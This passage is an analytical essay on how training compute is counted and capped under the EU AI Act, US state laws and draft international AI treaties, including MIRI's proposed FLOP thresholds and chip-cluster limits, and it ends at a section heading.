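An outsider often knows the chip-hours but not the utilisation. Meta reported spending 6.4 million H100-hours on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 (2024), which it trained on about 15 trillion tokens, as in the worked case. The two methods agree if utilisation was about 28 per cent. At the more usual 40 per cent, the chip-hours imply 9.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At 50 per cent, which the Commission assumes in its examples, they imply 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the main EU threshold of 10²⁵. The design-based formula puts the model well below that threshold.

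The peak speed also has to match the precision used in training. DeepSeek did much of V3's training in 8-bit arithmetic, so an analyst who multiplied the 16-bit peak by a typical utilisation would be off by a factor of two.

The Commission accepts an estimate if the developer believes it is accurate to within 30 per cent. That margin is much tighter than the factor-of-two uncertainty US officials claimed for estimates of Soviet nuclear test yields, but it still matters near a threshold. A developer that calculates 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP may in fact have used 1.04 × 10²⁵. The guidelines don't specify whether that developer should treat itself as below the threshold.

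### The thresholds in law

Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required developers in the United States to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, and set a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The order had no rule for counting operations. The Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finalized it when Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

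The AI Act (2024) uses a figure ten times lower. If training a general-purpose model takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total, the Act presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities", and its developer must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it. The Commission expects an estimate of training compute before the first large run begins.

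The developer can try to rebut the presumption, an option the MIRI draft agreement doesn't allow. The developer bears the burden of proving that the model falls short of the most advanced models. The Commission won't accept the argument that safety measures have made a highly capable model harmless.

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform many distinct tasks. The Commission wanted a test that small companies could apply easily, so it added a compute threshold. It normally treats a model as general-purpose if training took more than 10²³ FLOP and the model can produce text, speech, or images or video from a text description. The draft guidelines had proposed 10²² FLOP, according to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. The Commission raised the figure after it removed academic and non-profit research models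 from its reference examples.

The figure of 10²³ FLOP is roughly what developers use to train a model with a billion parameters, a size mentioned in the Act's preamble, on a large amount of data. The match is loose, since one of the Commission's eight reference models has 3.8 billion parameters but falls below 10²³ FLOP, while another has only 600 million but exceeds it because its developer used about 11 times as much text. The written definition also takes precedence over the number. A model that only transcribes speech isn't general-purpose even at 10²⁴ FLOP, and an unusually versatile model can be general-purpose below 10²³.

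The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act. But they show how the Commission intends to enforce it, and the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026.

California and New York went back to a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, defines a "frontier model" as a broadly trained, adaptable model whose training took more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation). The law's heavier duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

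New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026 (Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amended text from the New York State Senate defines a frontier model in the same words as California's law. The original version also required the compute to cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. An H100 at 40 per cent utilisation would need about 70 million hours to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, so if the hourly price fell below about $1.43, a developer could pass 10²⁶ and still avoid the law. The amendment removed that condition. It also replaced the compute-based test for large developers with one based on revenue (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*).

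### What goes into the total

#### Precision and repeated arithmetic

The European Commission counts every operation once, whatever its precision, and California and New York don't weight operations either. US export controls, by contrast, weight a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes.

The MIRI draft on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website has a stricter rule, under which a developer counts either the actual number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. The text gives no conversion rate, but if one 32-bit operation equals two 16-bit ones, a developer that completed the worked case in 32-bit arithmetic would report 1.26 × 10²⁵ FLOP. With 8-bit arithmetic it would still report 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so it couldn't reduce the count by using lower precision.

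The American laws cover integer operations as well as floating-point ones. The AI Act's threshold refers only to floating-point operations, so a developer that trained a model entirely in integer arithmetic could argue that none of its training compute counted. Training a large model this way would be unusual today, but a treaty might have to last for decades.

Programs also save memory by discarding intermediate results from the forward pass and recalculating them when the backward pass needs them. If a program repeats the whole forward pass, the chips perform eight operations per parameter and token instead of six, and the total in the worked case rises to 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The Commission excludes this extra work. An inspector who relied on the chips' activity counters would include it unless the developer could show how much there was.

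#### Failed and repeated runs

Suppose a developer finishes the 70-billion-parameter run, finds the model unusable and trains it again with different settings. The two runs together use 1.26 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the second run starts from scratch, the Commission seems to count only that run, because the first contributed nothing except what the staff learned from it. Both runs count if the second starts from the parameters of the first. This makes sense as a measure of what went into the model, but an inspector can't infer the counted total from the developer's electricity use.

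How to count compute is less clear when a run crashes. Developers save a copy of the model at intervals, and after a crash they return to the last copy and repeat the lost work. The guidelines have no rule for the lost work, which was part of the same run but doesn't affect the finished model. California and New York count "the original training run" without mentioning earlier attempts. Under the MIRI definition, a failed attempt is a separate training run, and so is a large search in which a developer trains many versions to compare their settings. The definition doesn't specify whether those runs count toward the total for the model the developer keeps.

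#### Synthetic data

Developers increasingly train models on text that other models have generated. Generating a token takes only a forward pass, which uses two operations per parameter. A model with 400 billion parameters therefore uses 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to generate 10 trillion tokens. The developer might keep only the best trillion and include them in the 15 trillion training tokens in the worked case.

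The Commission counts the compute used to generate all 10 trillion tokens, because the developer needed the rejected ones to find the good ones. This brings the total to 1.43 × 10²⁵, above the EU threshold. But the Commission doesn't count the compute used to generate synthetic data that anyone can access, since a developer may be unable to distinguish it from other public text. If the company put the trillion tokens it kept on a public website before training, it could apparently report 6.3 × 10²⁴ for the same model. Its competitors would get the data too, but a company that wants to avoid the duties might accept that.

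The California and New York laws cover the original run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications", but they don't mention synthetic data. They probably don't cover data that a developer generates before the run. MIRI's definition of a training run covers only processes that optimise parameters, so it seems to exclude generating data too.

#### Reinforcement learning

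Reinforcement learning uses compute both to generate attempts and to train on them. Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model generates 16 trillion tokens of attempts after its first training run and is then trained on 4 trillion of them. Generation takes 2.24 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and training takes 1.68 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Counting only the learning gives a total of 8.0 × 10²⁴, and including the attempts raises it to 1.02 × 10²⁵. For its lower threshold of 10²³, the Commission counts only compute that contributes directly to changing the parameters. For the 10²⁵ threshold, developers should count everything that adds to the model's capabilities, which appears to include the attempts. They may leave out the training of auxiliary models, such as a reward model that scores the attempts. California and New York include "computing for" reinforcement learning, a phrase broad enough to cover the attempts and possibly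 the reward model.

The count also continues after release, because the Commission treats all later training by the same developer as part of the same model's lifecycle. If a company released the model in the worked case and then used 5 × 10²³ FLOP for an update every quarter, it would pass 10²⁵ FLOP with the eighth update and have to notify the Commission.

#### Training another company's model

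Many companies download a model and train it further. Under the Commission's guidelines, such a company normally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. In the worked case, a third is 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The Commission chose a relative limit because the same change takes more compute on a larger model, and it acknowledges that few companies now exceed the limit.

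If the company doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, a fixed limit applies. The limit is a third of 10²⁵ if the original is a systemic-risk model, and otherwise a third of 10²³, or 3.3 × 10²². A company that trained the 70-billion-parameter model further could therefore face a limit 63 times lower just because the original developer kept its figures secret.

Several small changes can also add up. If one company adds 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to the model in the worked case, and another adds 2 × 10²⁴ to the result, the final model has taken 1.03 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total. Neither company used more than a third of the original model's compute, so perhaps nobody has to notify the Commission.

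California's law has a similar gap at a higher threshold. Its definition of a frontier model counts compute from both the original training run and later modifications, but it defines a "frontier developer" as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and another trains it further with the same amount. The model's total exceeds the 10²⁶ threshold, but on the most natural reading neither company is a frontier developer. The same wording, which New York copied, also keeps a small business that makes minor changes to a very large model from counting as a frontier developer.

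Under the MIRI draft, any further training of a model that existed before the treaty counts as post-training, however large the new run is and whoever carries it out.

#### Distillation and merging

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, the teacher. The Commission excludes the compute used to train the teacher but counts the compute used to generate text for the smaller model, unless that text is public. If the model in the worked case had a teacher that took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, its total would stay below the EU threshold before adding the compute for generated text. Counting the teacher's training would raise that total to 5.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

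Unlike California's law, which never included distillation, an early State Senate version of New York's RAISE Act covered any model that a developer distilled from a frontier model, regardless of the smaller model's compute. Legislators later limited this to distilled models with a compute cost above $5 million, and the 2026 amendment removed distillation from the definition.

Developers can also merge models by averaging their parameters, which takes almost no computation. The Commission adds up the training compute of all the merged models, so merging two separately trained 70-billion-parameter models gives 1.26 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But merged models often share an earlier training run. If a developer makes two variants of the worked case, each with another 10²⁴ FLOP, and then merges them, the total is 8.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the first run counts once and 1.46 × 10²⁵ if it counts twice. Counting it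 once is more sensible, but the guidelines don't cover this case.

| | EU AI Act and 2025 guidelines | California SB 53; New York RAISE Act as amended | US Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | MIRI draft agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | 10²⁵ for systemic risk; 10²³ for general-purpose models | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁴ |
| Precision | Every operation counts once | No weighting; includes integer operations | No weighting; includes integer operations | Actual or 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher |
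| Failed runs | Excluded if they yield only lessons | Not addressed | Not addressed | Each is a training run; adding them up is not addressed |
| Synthetic data | Included unless public | Not mentioned | Not addressed | Apparently excluded |
| Reinforcement learning | Included; reward models excluded | Included | Not addressed | Included |
| Training another party's model | Duties above one-third of the original compute | Original run included; duties depend on the developer's own use | Not addressed | Post-training |
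| Distillation | Teacher's training excluded | Not mentioned | Not addressed | Not mentioned |
| Merged models | All contributing models included | Not mentioned | Not addressed | Not mentioned |

The EU entries on synthetic data and reinforcement learning describe how to count compute toward the 10²⁵ threshold. No counting choice brings the worked case near 10²⁶, but the same uncertainty would arise under the American laws for a model with ten times the compute.

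### What a technical annex would have to fix

A treaty could leave such questions to a technical annex. The one below is invented, and the parties could reasonably choose other answers.

> A model's count includes all operations that adjust its parameters, produce its attempts in reinforcement learning, or generate data for its training. Data that the developer generates or commissions count even if the developer discards or publishes them. Each operation counts once, and an operation on numbers longer than 16 bits counts in proportion to their length. If a developer starts from existing parameters or merges several models, the count includes all the training that produced them, but any training they share counts once. The developer submits one count based on the model's design and another based on chip records. If the count from chip records is more than 30 per cent higher, it applies until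 the developer explains the difference. A model exceeds a threshold if its count plus 30 per cent is above that threshold.

The first rule prevents a company from excluding synthetic data from the count by publishing the data. It still exempts text that strangers have posted online, because the developer can't know how much compute went into it. The count would still exclude reward models, as it does in the EU. The parties may regret excluding them if reinforcement learning comes to depend on very large reward models.

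The third rule requires records that often don't exist. A developer that releases a model's parameters would have to publish the model's compute count with them, and the parties would need a default figure for older models. The default shouldn't be lower than the true count, because developers would then have a reason to withhold their figures. The EU's fixed limit is strict towards the company that modifies a model, although the original developer has the information.

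Under the fourth rule, the Llama 3 case would prompt an enquiry if the chip-based count assumed 40 per cent utilisation, because 9.1 × 10²⁴ is about 44 per cent above 6.3 × 10²⁴. Meta might well have an innocent explanation, such as chips that stood idle after breakdowns. To check it, inspectors would need the training logs and the model's design, which companies guard as trade secrets. Chip records reveal less, but inspectors can't use them to distinguish repeated arithmetic from useful training. California's legislators recognised part of this problem in SB 53, which requires the state's Department of Technology, when it recommends changes to the definitions, to consider whether parties other than the developer can verify that a model is covered, and whether a developer can tell before training begins.

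The fifth rule lowers a threshold of 10²⁵ to about 7.7 × 10²⁴ in practice. Without the rule, a government could let its developers plan runs just below the limit and attribute any excess to measurement error. A smaller margin would be fairer to honest developers, but only if inspectors could measure compute accurately enough to support it.

The annex omits distillation because it is only partly a counting problem. If the teacher model's training compute counted, any small model that learned from a very large one would exceed the threshold, including a harmless program that sorts customer emails. If it didn't count, a government that had trained a large model before the treaty could use it to teach a series of smaller ones, all below the limit. A possible middle course, based on the first version of New York's law, is a separate rule for distilled models with a minimum size. For a treaty,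 that minimum should probably be in FLOP rather than money, so that the parties don't have to agree on what an hour of computing costs in Beijing and in Texas.

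## The numbers in draft AI treaties

Parties that agree on how to count FLOP still have to decide how many a developer may use. Researchers and campaigners, not governments, have written the drafts that propose specific thresholds. Across these drafts, the lowest threshold ranges from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, and the requirement attached to it ranges from an audit to an outright ban.

### A compute cap from 2023

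*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed two thresholds. Each party would have to prohibit the development, transfer, possession and use of civilian and military AI systems above the Moratorium Threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers and users of systems above the lower Danger Threshold of 10²¹ FLOP would have to show that they followed safeguards, such as information security, outside audits and forecasts of dangerous capabilities.

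Both figures were strict even for 2023. GPT-3, already three years old, had used about 300 times the Danger Threshold, and GPT-4 about 20 times the Moratorium Threshold. The text bans possession and use as well as development, with no exception for existing systems, so the United States would have had to make OpenAI shut down GPT-4. A single H100 running at 40 per cent of its peak speed reaches the lower threshold, 10²¹ FLOP, in 29 days, so regulators would have had to supervise individual researchers as well as companies. Miotti doesn't explain either figure, but acknowledges that both are imperfect proxies and provides for a review at least once a year.

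A separate clause bans human-level AI regardless of its training compute. Miotti defines this as AI that performs as well as humans at a wide variety of intellectual tasks, but doesn't name the tasks or a test. A developer could therefore stay below 10²⁴ FLOP and still be accused of breaking the treaty. At first, no neutral body would exist to judge the accusation, because the parties promise only to negotiate over an international agency once the treaty is in force.

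### Audits above an unspecified threshold

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) compares Miotti's proposal with several others. Robert Trager and colleagues suggest regulating training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and the campaign group PauseAI suggests 10²⁵. Tolga Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation would reserve training above 10²³ FLOP for a joint international laboratory and prohibit all training above 2.5 × 10²⁵. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose a similar structure without numbers, in which a joint laboratory would develop models above a "tolerable" level of risk and nobody would develop them above an "unacceptable" one.

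Scholefield and colleagues propose their own conditional AI safety treaty, also without a number. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would set the threshold and decide how to calculate it. Crossing it would not be a violation, but the institutes or other public bodies would then test the model at intervals during development, with access to its inner workings. Accredited private firms could audit the developer's security and management. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, governments would have to ensure that the developer paused.

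In this design, the threshold only selects models for closer examination. If the parties set it somewhat too low, a harmless model has to undergo an audit, but its developer can still finish the model. So the exact value matters less than it would in a ban, but the parties would have to agree on what the audit shows.

Judging whether a risk is "unacceptable" could be harder than agreeing on a number. The term is qualitative, and Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that existing tests can't settle it. The UK's institute says its evaluations can't certify a system as safe. Luca Righetti, whom they also cite, points out that a model that can't answer hard biology questions probably can't help a novice make a biological weapon, but a model that answers them all may not be able to help either. Since the institutes have to be convinced that the risk is acceptable, they could pause or approve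 almost any large model, depending on how strict they are.

The institutes could ask developers for a safety case, an argument from evidence that the risk stays below a stated level. US nuclear regulators, for example, aim to keep the chance of damage to a reactor's core below one in 10,000 per year. Engineers can estimate that chance partly from records of how pumps and valves fail, but no comparable records exist for AI systems more capable than today's.

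Each institute would also have to rely on its foreign counterparts, because governments are unlikely to give another country's testers full access to sensitive models. Chinese officials would have to accept American findings about American models, and vice versa. When Scholefield and colleagues wrote, China had no official institute of this kind, although five Chinese institutions together did similar work.

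### Limits built into chips

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a "pause button", a worldwide system for stopping training runs above a critical amount of compute. They prefer a compute threshold to a test of dangerous capabilities because testers can only look for dangers they have thought of, and because regulators can act on compute before the model exists. They don't choose a value, but they cite examples from regulatory proposals of 10²⁵ FLOP for a training run and 10²⁰ FLOP/s for cluster capacity. They suggest that a panel of experts should revise the limits regularly.

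If a treaty used both figures, regulators who watched only the clusters above the capacity figure would miss many of the runs that the FLOP limit was meant to cover. A speed of 10²⁰ FLOP/s is the peak of about 101,000 H100s, which would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about three days at 40 per cent utilisation. A cluster a tenth as large would be far below the capacity figure but would still reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about a month.

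Al Ramiah and colleagues would rely less on monitoring by regulators and more on the chips themselves. In one design, manufacturers seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a small supervising processor, which counts the operations and attaches a record to every intermediate result. The total for the finished model is the sum of these records, traced back to the random parameters from which training began. In a simpler design, each chip has a licence for a fixed number of operations and stops or slows severely when it has used them up. A licence for 10²¹ FLOP would last a constantly busy H100 about a month. A national regulator or treaty body would then decide whether to renew it.

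The sealed hardware doesn't exist yet and would need several years of research. Manufacturers could add licences to existing chips within about a year by updating their firmware, but a well-funded owner might be able to tamper with it. A licence also limits the computation done by each chip, while the threshold applies to each model. A thousand chips with licences for 10²¹ FLOP each can perform 10²⁴ in total, on one model or on a thousand, so the licensing authority would still need a way to determine how much computation went into each model.

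### Three training thresholds in the MIRI draft agreement

The MIRI draft agreement gives specific values and more reasons for them than the other proposals. It divides training runs as follows:

- Up to 10²² FLOP, the Monitored Threshold, developers need no approval and face no oversight.
- From there to 10²⁴ FLOP, the Strict Threshold, they need approval before they start and must accept monitoring.
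- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal unless the Coalition Technical Body has authorised an exception.
- For post-training, the prohibition begins at 10²³ FLOP.

MIRI's example agreement limits the FLOP used to train a model, though its drafters would have preferred to limit what the model can do. According to *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, developers learn a model's capabilities only after training it, and by then it may be impossible to contain. Developers can calculate the FLOP before training, and inspectors who monitor the chips can check the figure.

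#### The ban above 10²⁴

The Strict Threshold is slightly below the training compute of several models that were close to the state of the art in 2025, including DeepSeek-V3 (about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP), DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴, by MIRI's estimate). A run at the threshold would cost around a million dollars and could train a 70-billion-parameter model on about 2.4 trillion tokens, roughly a sixth of the number Meta used for Llama 3.

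The drafters expected models at this level to be safe with the methods of 2025, and they wanted a margin for better methods. MIRI assumed that an agreement would take effect one to two years later and that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. On those assumptions, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP at entry into force could produce a model as capable as one that took between 3 × 10²⁴ and 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP when MIRI wrote, a range that includes all three models above. The cap would therefore be less strict on its first day than it looks on paper, and each further year of delay would use up more of the margin.

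MIRI describes the 10²⁴ FLOP threshold as a gamble that nobody can train a superintelligence with that much compute using the methods and data available when the agreement begins. The draft's restrictions on research are meant to prevent the development of better methods that would make this more likely.

#### The ban on post-training above 10²³

The lower limit for post-training is mainly meant for models that predate the agreement. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and MIRI's *Summary* cites an estimate of about 30 above 10²⁵. Many developers had published the parameters, so governments couldn't realistically stop people from using the models. The drafters thought governments could stop large modifications, which need many chips for a long time.

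Under a limit of 10²³ FLOP, a company could train a 70-billion-parameter model further on about 240 billion tokens, which is plenty for adapting it to a law firm's documents or teaching it another language. Large-scale reinforcement learning would exceed the limit. The earlier worked example, for a model of the same size, uses about 39 times the limit if the compute for generating attempts is counted along with the compute for learning from them, and about 17 times if only the learning is counted.

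The wording covers more than the stated reason requires, because the draft defines post-training as any run after a model's first training, including for new models. A developer that had trained a new model with 5 × 10²³ FLOP couldn't use another 2 × 10²³ on reinforcement learning, although the total would be below the Strict Threshold. It could legally have used the full 7 × 10²³ on the first run. If the drafters were concerned only with older models, the clause should probably be limited to them.

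#### Monitoring above 10²²

10²² FLOP is enough to train a model with a billion parameters on about 1.7 trillion tokens. Such models have seemed harmless so far, and hobbyists are unlikely to use that much compute by accident. By monitoring the range above this level, the technical body could also see whether developers were getting more capability from the same compute and, if so, propose lower thresholds.

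MIRI considers the 10²² FLOP threshold a second gamble. Inspectors would not check which methods developers use below it, so the threshold has to be safe even if someone secretly improves on the methods the agreement permits.

The European Commission usually treats a model as general-purpose only if its training exceeds 10²³ FLOP, ten times the Monitored Threshold. A run of 10²² FLOP would cost only about $10,000 at the rate MIRI gives for the Strict Threshold. Many university groups and small companies can afford that, so the technical body would have to deal with far more developers than the few that now train the largest models.

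### Two procedures for approval

The two published versions of the draft have the same training thresholds but different rules for the band between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. In the November 2025 version, a government has to report a run to the Coalition Technical Body before it starts. The report includes the training code, the data and an estimate of the FLOP. The body's staff may examine the data only under supervision, and the developer keeps a log of their access. Inspectors representing the United States and China then visit the training facility, check that the code uses only techniques from an approved list, and give written approval. Either side can refuse or ask for changes.

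Under *Article IV* of the version on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, governments report to an international agency, the ISIA, and national inspectors have no role in the approval procedure. If the agency doesn't reply within 30 days, the developer may start. The agency can extend this period any number of times by giving notice that it needs more time, but a government that considers the delay excessive can appeal to the agency's director or to the Executive Council, the agreement's governing body.

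Both versions allow the authority to request copies of the model during training and to pause a run if the model shows worrying capabilities or behaviour. Both also allow it to approve small changes in advance, such as adjustments to settings, so that developers don't have to wait for a new decision each time.

The 30-day rule protects developers from an agency that is understaffed or forgetful. It does little against an agency that wants to obstruct them, since a short notice stops the 30-day period and a developer would then depend on its government to appeal. The rule also carries a risk for everyone else, because an agency that received 1,000 reports in a month but had staff to read only 300 would have to send a notice for each of the other 700 or let those activities proceed unexamined.

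Requiring written approval removes the risk that a run begins before anyone has examined it. But it gives Washington and Beijing each a veto over every run in the band, including those in other countries. A French hospital training a model with 3 × 10²² FLOP would need consent from both, and the article sets no deadline for their decisions. Each government would have some reason to treat the other's companies fairly, since it would want the same for its own, but France would have no inspector who could withhold approval in return.

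The versions also differ on secrecy. In the first, the technical body passes information about declared runs to the United States and China to help them verify compliance independently. Under the website version, the agency can share such information only if it finds a violation. Developers would presumably prefer the website version, because their training code is valuable to competitors in both countries. A suspicious government would prefer the first, because it wouldn't have to trust the agency's judgement.

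The parties could combine the two procedures. Silence could count as approval for runs between 10²² and 10²³ FLOP, which are likely to be the most common, while larger runs would need written approval. Inspectors could then spend their time on the runs closest to the prohibited level.

### The companion limit on hardware

Because a secret training run would go unreported, the draft also limits the hardware that anyone may operate without monitoring. It defines a covered chip cluster as a set of AI chips with a combined speed greater than that of 16 H100s. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, governments would have to locate all such clusters and place them in declared facilities. They would also have to give the technical body a register of the chips and update it at least every 90 days. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely if they had to move them to another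 building.

The limit is 15,840 trillion FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, or 253,440 on the TPP scale that US export controls use. The number 15,840 is also the TPP of a single H100, so the limit equals 16 H100s. In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000, and MIRI compares such a cluster to that of a well-funded university lab. The limit would allow up to 107 of the slower H20s that NVIDIA designed for China, but a single server with eight B200s would exceed it. The new US rule on rented computing power begins at 12 million TPP, about 47 times as high.

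The drafters chose the hardware limit to fit the training thresholds. A limit on speed sets a minimum time for any given number of FLOP. They assumed that the owner trains in 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles an H100's peak speed to about 1,980 trillion FLOP/s, and keeps the chips at 50 per cent of that peak:

> speed of the cluster = 16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s
>
> time to 10²² FLOP = 10²² ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 631,000 seconds, or 7.3 days
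>
> time to 10²⁴ FLOP = 100 × 7.3 days = 730 days, or two years

The owner of the largest unmonitored cluster could therefore pass the Monitored Threshold in about a week but would need two years to reach the Strict Threshold. MIRI notes that a run of that length would be unprecedented and that someone might detect it. These estimates use assumptions that favour the owner. With 16-bit arithmetic and 40 per cent utilisation, the same cluster would need 18 days to pass the Monitored Threshold and five years to reach the Strict Threshold.

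The hardware limit offers less protection against illegal post-training. By the same calculation, 16 H100s reach 10²³ FLOP in 73 days, a normal length for a training run. For that amount of post-training to take two years as well, the parties would have to lower the hardware limit to fewer than two H100s, and governments would then have to look for single machines in offices.

#### When separate chips count as one cluster

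The draft adds up chips that belong to a "networked cluster", and meeting any one of three tests is enough to belong.

The first test is physical co-location. Three servers with eight H100s each, in the same building, form a covered cluster of 24 chips even if three companies own them and no cable connects them. Two such servers hold 16 chips, the most the limit allows. The test is easy to apply because an inspector only has to count chips, but the draft doesn't define how close together they must be. The example refers to one building, so parties could dispute whether chips in two buildings on the same campus are co-located.

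Under the second test, chips in different machines count together if the machines can exchange more than 25 gigabits per second in total. Connections inside data centres are usually faster than this, and home and office internet connections are slower, so the threshold separates the two without anyone having to examine the software.

The third test has no numeric threshold. Chips count together if their owner has networked them to perform workloads together, whatever the connection speed or distance. To apply the test, an inspector needs to know what the chips are doing, much as US officials applying the export rule on "linked data centers" need to know whether data centres work as one. In April 2026 the drafters added a criterion for accelerator memory, the fast memory attached to AI chips, to cover dispersed hardware better, as MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during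 an AI pause* (2026) describes.

The table lists the thresholds in these drafts and who applies them.

| Draft | Threshold | Duty at the threshold | Deciding body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-cap treaty (2023) | 10²¹ FLOP | Developers and users show that they follow safeguards | National regulators |
| Compute-cap treaty (2023) | 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibition, including possession and use | Governments; later an international agency |
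| Conditional treaty (2025) | Left open | Audits, and a pause if the risk is unacceptable | AI safety institutes; governments enforce the pause |
| Pause button (2025) | Left open; cites 10²⁵ FLOP and 10²⁰ FLOP/s | Chips stop or need a new licence | National regulator or treaty body |
| MIRI draft, November 2025 version | 10²² FLOP | Advance report, written approval and monitoring | US and Chinese inspectors; Coalition Technical Body |
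| MIRI draft, website version | 10²² FLOP | Advance report; 30 days' silence counts as approval | ISIA |
| MIRI draft, both versions | 10²³ FLOP for post-training | Prohibition | Technical body or ISIA may order a discovered run to stay halted |
| MIRI draft, both versions | 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibition, apart from authorised exceptions | Technical body or ISIA, subject to the Executive Council |
| MIRI draft, November 2025 version | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Registration, declared facility and monitoring | Coalition Technical Body |

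### Objections to the values

An obvious objection to the MIRI thresholds is that people already use models far above them. Grok 4 was trained with an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 500 times the Strict Threshold. The Washington Naval Treaty also set limits below existing levels, but the MIRI draft is gentler in one respect, since it doesn't require anyone to delete a model. The public would therefore keep its current AI services and lose only potential improvements.

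MIRI proposes such a low cap to prevent superintelligence. It would accept models better than today's if it knew how much better they could safely be. Because it doesn't know, it recommends staying below the existing frontier as a precaution. MIRI contrasts this aim with that of someone worried about unemployment, who might want to prevent any model better than today's because even small improvements could eliminate jobs.

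The exception for existing models makes the agreement easier for the United States and China to accept than for other countries. American and Chinese companies would keep the large models they had trained before it took effect. A country without one could not train its own under the cap, and would depend on foreign companies or on models whose parameters are public. The Non-Proliferation Treaty created a similar division between states that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 and all others, and governments without the weapons have complained about it ever since.

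Another objection is that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, and MIRI agrees. Researchers can use scaling laws to estimate a model's error in predicting text from its training compute, but only while methods and data stay the same. A lower error also doesn't directly show whether a model can do something such as design a weapon or carry out AI research. MIRI compares the situation to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, and argues that the right decision is to brake hard.

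The comparison supports caution, but it doesn't help to choose between 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP, because a driver who knows nothing about the distance has no reason to stop at one point rather than another. The record of existing models is more useful for choosing a value. MIRI considered the largest models of 2025 not yet dangerous in the relevant sense, though perhaps close to some dangerous capabilities. Training those models had taken far more than 10²⁴ FLOP. If MIRI was right, a cap of 10²⁵ would also have been below the danger level at the time, with a smaller margin. The choice between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ depends on how long the agreement has to last and how well its research restrictions work. The drafters describe their numbers as guesses that need further study.

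The hardware limit of 16 H100s has to keep training runs below the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, which 64 H100s would reach in six months. Some would call the limit too strict, because 16 H100s would need about a thousand years to match Grok 4's training compute, even on the drafters' favourable assumptions. But anyone who wants a more generous hardware limit has to argue for a higher training threshold first.

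The limit of 16 is also hard to enforce. The drafters think that intelligence agencies can use size and power consumption to find data centres with 100,000 H100s easily, and can probably find those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect that clusters below 100 may be quite hard to find. MIRI concedes that clusters of 16 probably can't be monitored reliably. Governments would have to rely on sales records, mandatory reporting, informants and interviews with technicians.

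Missing one small cluster would matter little, since its owner would need two years to reach the Strict Threshold. Missing hundreds would matter more. It would also reduce trust, because each government would know that the other could have overlooked many clusters, or pretended to, and neither could prove otherwise. The dispute over Soviet nuclear tests arose in similar conditions, though those tests produced a signal that foreign stations could record.

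The drafters suggest that the parties could start with the data centres they can find. Governments might have ten days to declare all data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents, another 30 days for those with more than 10,000, and later deadlines for smaller ones. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 made a similar concession by leaving out underground nuclear tests, which were hard to detect from abroad. A gradual start would give a dishonest government more time to hide chips, but it would let the others check the largest clusters first.

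Those clusters pose a different problem because they could exceed the cap almost at once. A declared data centre with 100,000 H100s would need only about seven hours to perform 10²⁴ FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation. If its government expelled the inspectors and openly broke the agreement, other governments would have very little time to react, whereas the limits on Iran's centrifuges were supposed to give them a year. The drafters acknowledge that destroying the chips and the factories could extend the delay to a decade or more. They chose to keep the chips so that people could continue using existing AI services, and they rely on close monitoring and a credible threat of enforcement to deter governments from breaking the agreement.

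## How well a compute threshold tracks capability

All of these drafts limit training compute because of what a capable model might do. Compute measures capability only indirectly, so even a treaty with exact counting rules and honest inspectors could stop harmless training or fail to cover a dangerous model.

### The case for compute

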